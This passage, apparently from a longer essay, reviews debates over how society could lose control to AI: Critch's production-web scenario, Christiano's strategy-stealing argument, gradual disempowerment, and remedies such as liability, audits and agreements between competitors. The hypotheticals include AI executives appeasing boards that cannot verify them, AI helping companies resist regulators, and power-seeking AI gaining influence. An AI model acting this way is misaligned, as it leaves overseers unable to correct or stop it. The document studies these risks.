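In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published one of the best-known scenarios. He and Stuart Russell retold it in *TASRA* (2023), a survey of ways AI could harm society as a whole.

1. Software companies sell management assistants that recommend profitable decisions. Managers find that they can automate almost all of their own work, and a version for engineers starts to improve the assistants.
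2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, goods become cheaper, and life improves in almost every country.
3. Some companies insist on keeping people involved. They can't match their rivals' prices, so they close or automate.
4. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, because those deals close fastest. Together they can now run without input from anyone else. This is the production web.
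5. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and the boards can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them.
6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen start to run out.

Critch also describes versions in which engineering is automated before management, or in which banks adapt to the new companies. They end the same way because competitive pressure leads to the same outcome, whoever takes each step. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where persuading everyone to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave the group. Similarly, correcting one company's AI may achieve less than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

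Better oversight and better AI motives would prevent some of the failures in steps 5 and 6. Boards with perfect verification would know whom their companies served. The companies in *TASRA* also pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their AI systems learned by imitating business leaders. If work on AI motives succeeded, the systems would pursue what the shareholders want instead. The remedies would leave the first four steps, in which most people are better off, and the pressure to compete. Critch and his critics disagree about whether that pressure is enough to cause the disaster.

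### What an aligned chief executive would decide

Christiano questioned the story in an online exchange with Critch. He wrote that an aligned company would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but he couldn't see where it would use its resources against its own shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, an AI that cared about the shareholders would work as hard to secure both as it did to build factories. An honest AI chief executive could also tell the board where things were heading. Christiano asked Critch what such an AI would decide as its company stopped benefiting people.

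Critch replied that the trouble starts with the AI's meetings with its company's board. At first they are regular, which keeps the AI's decisions close to what the board wants. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down and asks for fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop, and Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle.

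A small example shows why loyal AI might not help. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both keep the meetings. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and its rival earns 4. If both drop them, each ends up with 7, after subtracting the harm that hasty decisions do to its own shareholders. Each company does better by dropping the meetings whatever its rival does, since 12 is more than 10 and 7 is more than 4. Two perfectly loyal AIs that can't make a deal would therefore both recommend dropping them, and perfect verification would only confirm the figures. Each company would end up with 7 instead of the 10 it could have had if both had kept the meetings.

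Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, thought alignment might solve this problem too. An AI that serves its board well would notice the missing 3 and look for a binding agreement, or help design AI systems that could make one. In the example, this works if each company can verify that the other is keeping its promise and if the law allows the deal.

Christiano also denied that Critch's AI was aligned. He would call a system misaligned if it kept him happy with each decision while moving further from what he really wanted. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This applies the same arithmetic as the 10,000 code changes to a whole economy, and it again assumes that the errors all go in one direction and nobody corrects them.

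The two accounts imply different decisions as the story goes on.

| Stage | Critch's AI, which follows the board's latest instruction | Christiano's AI, which protects what the board really wants |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals automate | Automates too | Automates too |
| Meetings slow the company down | Warns the board, then holds fewer | Warns the board, and keeps its decisions within what the board would accept |
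| Profits accumulate | Reinvests to keep up with rivals | Reinvests, but hands over the proceeds when shareholders ask |
| Food and water run short | Keeps producing as long as its rivals do | Secures food and water for its shareholders and tries to negotiate a halt |

Critch's AI has good motives in the sense that it wants what its principal wants now, given the competition. Christiano's is closer to an AI that wants what its principal would want on reflection. Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much effort the meetings took. By this measure, the AI was only slightly misaligned if a small team could bring it back into line in a couple of days, but the company had a serious alignment problem all along if that took much of the effort that went into training it.

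Rohin Shah compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano. He concluded that failures of alignment and coordination both make such stories much more plausible, and that without either one the stories would not seem very plausible. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought this mattered less than which problem a person found more interesting.

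If Shah is right, successfully improving AI motives would probably be enough to prevent the ending in which people run out of oxygen. Milder losses could remain, as in the example where the two companies each lose 3 without endangering anyone's life.

### Copying the strategies of a power-seeking AI

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano had given a more general reason to expect aligned AI to protect people. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. For example, if an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips gets rich by founding companies, an aligned AI can found similar companies and give the money to its owners. If the assumption holds, people who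 control 99 percent of the world's resources today should end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

Christiano considers this a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is a failure of alignment, but several others don't depend on one. A small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority couldn't usefully copy that threat. Large organizations might also work better when they pursue something like short-term metrics, so society might end up optimizing those. Christiano worries less about this because he thinks institutions are currently much weaker than the people in them.

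The last item on Christiano's list is closest to short-termism. People care about many things besides their influence on the distant future. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1 percent of all resources and spends everything on future influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99 percent on it. The AI's 1 percent then competes with 9.9 percent from people, which gives it about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss, which the majority might recover by taxing savers.

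He made a similar point to Critch about competition between people. He estimated that if people save 99 percent of their income on average and one person saves 95 percent, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31 percent. By either figure, someone who spends moderately loses ground to competitors very slowly.

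Wei Dai's objection to AI that defers too closely to its user's short-term wishes applies here too. Some winning strategies will be too complex for the user to understand, so an AI that respects the user's limits can't copy them. Christiano answered that by a short-term wish he meant something more like making money and keeping the user in control of it, rather than "start a car company".

Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had used much narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing one bug. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow wishes to make the AI seem safe and broad ones to make it seem competitive. Christiano said that the narrow examples described only one step in building the AI, and that the finished system would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources would be useful later.

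At the support desk, a lot depends on what the managers ask for. If they ask the AI to keep the company able to do whatever they later decide is best, it has a reason to protect customers' goodwill, which is useful for many plans, but if they ask for renewals this quarter, they get the lock-ins. The strategy-stealing argument shows at most that aligned AI could give people the means to look after the future, and they may still use those means for something else. Christiano himself worries about people who don't understand or care about the long term, and about "AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up".

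### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it, which they call gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how this would happen. AI would replace people's labor and decisions in the economy, produce much of the culture that shapes what people want, and let states govern without democratic participation.

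The researcher Tom Davidson objected that the convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Otherwise, people could have AI systems invest on their behalf, and governments could tax what AI earns.

Kulveit replied that by "aligned" he meant an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants without going badly wrong. He thinks people could lose power even if AI systems met that standard. He accepts that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Davidson thought that meeting even the lower standard would remove most of the danger.

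Kulveit thinks it also matters whom the AI is aligned with. A government department's AI might be loyal to the department rather than to the minister who nominally runs it. He compares this to the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has little say in how it is spent. One reader objected that kings in England and France lost their power through rebellions and executions, which everyone noticed. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals.

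One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might prefer not to. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterward. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, because people need power now to have any later. Davidson thought this still involved misaligned AI, since the leader could hand over to an AI that represents human interests. But a leader who cares only about the next hundred years has no reason to give up anything extra for that, and an AI that shared the leader's priorities wouldn't insist on it.

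A different critic named three conditions that would make the scenario much less likely:

- AI systems are aligned well enough that their creators can easily prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements.
- Nobody gives productive AI systems strong property rights before people are confident of their alignment.
- No country faces a war in which risking humanity's destruction seems worthwhile.

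Under these conditions, the critic argued, owners and politicians would know what their AI systems were doing and could stop them. One of the paper's authors thought that people could lose much of their power even if none of these conditions fully broke down. Much of the harm wouldn't require lies. A chief executive who sees the company doing damage to stay competitive can close a department but can't make rivals close theirs. The critic still saw no reason why shareholders would lose their profits, and asked for a concrete story in which they did.

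A defender of the paper proposed a simpler model. One group asks its AI for as much power as possible, while a second group asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first group would win. Another critic replied that once alignment is solved, the second group's AI can gather power in the same way and defer to people only about how that power is finally used. The critic estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1 percent of world output, so keeping people alive would cost little, and concluded that the second group would win almost half the time.

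The critic's odds were much worse if alignment was not solved. Suppose the second group is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and spends one month on safety work that succeeds half the time. It wins only if it starts more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so it wins with its AI under control one time in six. These numbers are invented, but they show how much work on AI motives could matter even in a race. They reveal little about who "its people" are. The critic accepted that most people might lose their jobs while a few kept control.

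According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI systems that put power first will probably gain influence at the expense of the rest, and this could lead to catastrophe even with aligned AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the scenario to everyday use. It suggests that teams of people and AI might produce work that fits human values less well than people's own work, but still win because they are more efficient. The study's data come from conversations with Claude, so they don't test whether such teams win.

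Jedlička thinks that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody mounts a serious opposition. Real people interpret events, form movements and change course. They also act on what they expect, as in a bank run, where fear of a collapse can cause one. This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth decline, although the resistance might bring dangerous conflicts of its own. The objection applies best to harms that people notice and can blame on someone, and less to minor ones like a slightly annoying two-year contract, which few customers would organize against.

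### Would people reverse the drift?

The researcher Carl Shulman expects that people with fairly well aligned AI would quickly use it to reverse this kind of drift. In the exchange with Critch, he pointed out that a few governments hold much of the world's economic power and already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. He argued that if honest AI advisers told these governments' leaders that they and everyone else were about to die, the leaders would have the motive and the means to stop it. They are also few enough to make a bargain feasible.

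Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with such advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10 percent chance that a race to the bottom between cultures will end in human extinction this century. Both views are personal judgments.

Shulman's argument is strongest for a disaster that would kill the people who could prevent it. It is much weaker when the harm falls on others or comes after those in charge have left, as with the lock-ins.

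Clarke, who gave the example of the police chief protecting his statistics, lists five mechanisms that could make such a drift permanent. The second column applies them to a world where both remedies succeed.

| What makes the drift permanent | If verification and motive work both succeed |
|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and failures of collective action | Survives, because everyone can see the trade-off and still take the short-run gain |
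| Regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems block reform | Survives, although better evidence makes misleading claims easier to expose |
| Genuine uncertainty about whether the systems do harm | Shrinks where the dispute is about facts, survives where it is about values |
| Dependence on the systems | Survives in part, since loyal AI could help people prepare to manage without it, if they ask |
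| Resistance from the AI systems themselves | Disappears, unless their owners tell them to resist |

The exception in the last row could be important, because an AI that is loyal to a company may help it fight a regulator, even if the AI has no hidden aim. *TASRA* compares this to the oil industry, which people built and run, but which is very hard to regulate because oil companies interfere with the regulators.

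Stories like these can show that a set of assumptions is consistent, and arguing about them can reveal which assumption matters most. Christiano's question about the production web showed how much depends on what "aligned" covers. But they can't establish how likely their endings are. If each of six steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, all six happen only 26 percent of the time.

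Critch's different versions partly address this, because an ending that can be reached by several routes can be more likely than any one route. Having several routes helps less if they all share a doubtful assumption. One reader noted that nearly all of Critch's stories assume that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient option. But large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can push back.

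### Remedies aimed at the principals

The unfixed problems in the table depend mostly on principals' goals and incentives, so the remaining remedies have to change one or the other.

Under the liability rules that Catalini and colleagues favor, the timing of the payment could matter as much as the amount. Suppose the support desk's managers weigh a cost two years away at three tenths of its full value, and a court would certainly make the company pay customers 30 then. The managers would count this as 9, less than the 10 they gain now, so they would still offer the lock-ins. To deter them, the payment would have to exceed about 33, or about 67 if the company had only an even chance of having to pay. If the company had to buy insurance against the claims in advance, at a price that reflected the full harm, the managers would face a cost of 30 this quarter. The insurer would have to predict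 the harm to set that price, so better verification would make this remedy more effective.

Longer-horizon pay would suit the case of the executive who expects to be fired for missing a target. This executive loses 25 by refusing the lock-ins and 20 by approving them, because approval harms the company. A deferred payment that depends on refusing and is worth more than 5 today would make refusing the better choice, provided that the executive still receives it after being fired. But pay may be the wrong place to start, since bonuses were seldom the motive in the survey by Graham and colleagues. Deferred pay also wouldn't address harm that falls only on customers, since that harm doesn't lower the company's later value.

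Outside auditors could compare things that managers have no reason to compare, such as how customers feel when their contracts end. But if the auditors look only at the accounts, managers may respond by cutting useful projects, as the same survey suggested.

*TASRA* argues that audits of single companies will not be enough, because many companies may together cause a harm that no single one is responsible for or can even notice. Critch and Russell want institutions that watch how AI systems interact across the whole economy and assess whether people could still shut them down or redirect them. As one possible starting point, they cite a proposal to make companies report large AI computing clusters, such as those with more than 1,000 AI chips.

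Their precedent is food safety. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health even though nobody could detect the lead in a single meal, and regulation now prevents this. This is an encouraging example of a society controlling a harm that builds up unnoticed. But unlike a company's preference for this quarter over the next two years, lead is easy to measure once someone decides to look for it, and almost everyone agrees that it is bad.

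Agreements between competitors are the most direct answer to the problem of the two boards. In that example, a fine of 4 for dropping the meetings would be enough to make both companies keep them. If its rival kept the meetings, a company would earn 8 by dropping them and 10 by keeping them. If its rival dropped them, it would earn 3 by dropping them and 4 by keeping them. Someone would have to detect violations, which good verification makes easier, and someone would need the authority to collect the fine.

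The historical evidence is mixed. Shulman notes that the major powers have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons, while another participant cites slow progress on climate change as a reason for pessimism. Anthropic's dropped pledge suggests that a promise is fragile when competitors haven't made the same one. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that the parties to an agreement also have to divide the gains, usually with no clearly correct way to do it.

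Companies can also make agreements that harm other people. Two software companies could agree to keep their two-year lock-ins, leaving unhappy customers with nowhere better to go. Antitrust law, which Critch mentions as an obstacle, exists partly to prevent such deals. Loyal AI systems might negotiate either kind of agreement quickly and monitor it cheaply, but they would represent the companies, so customers would need someone else to represent them.
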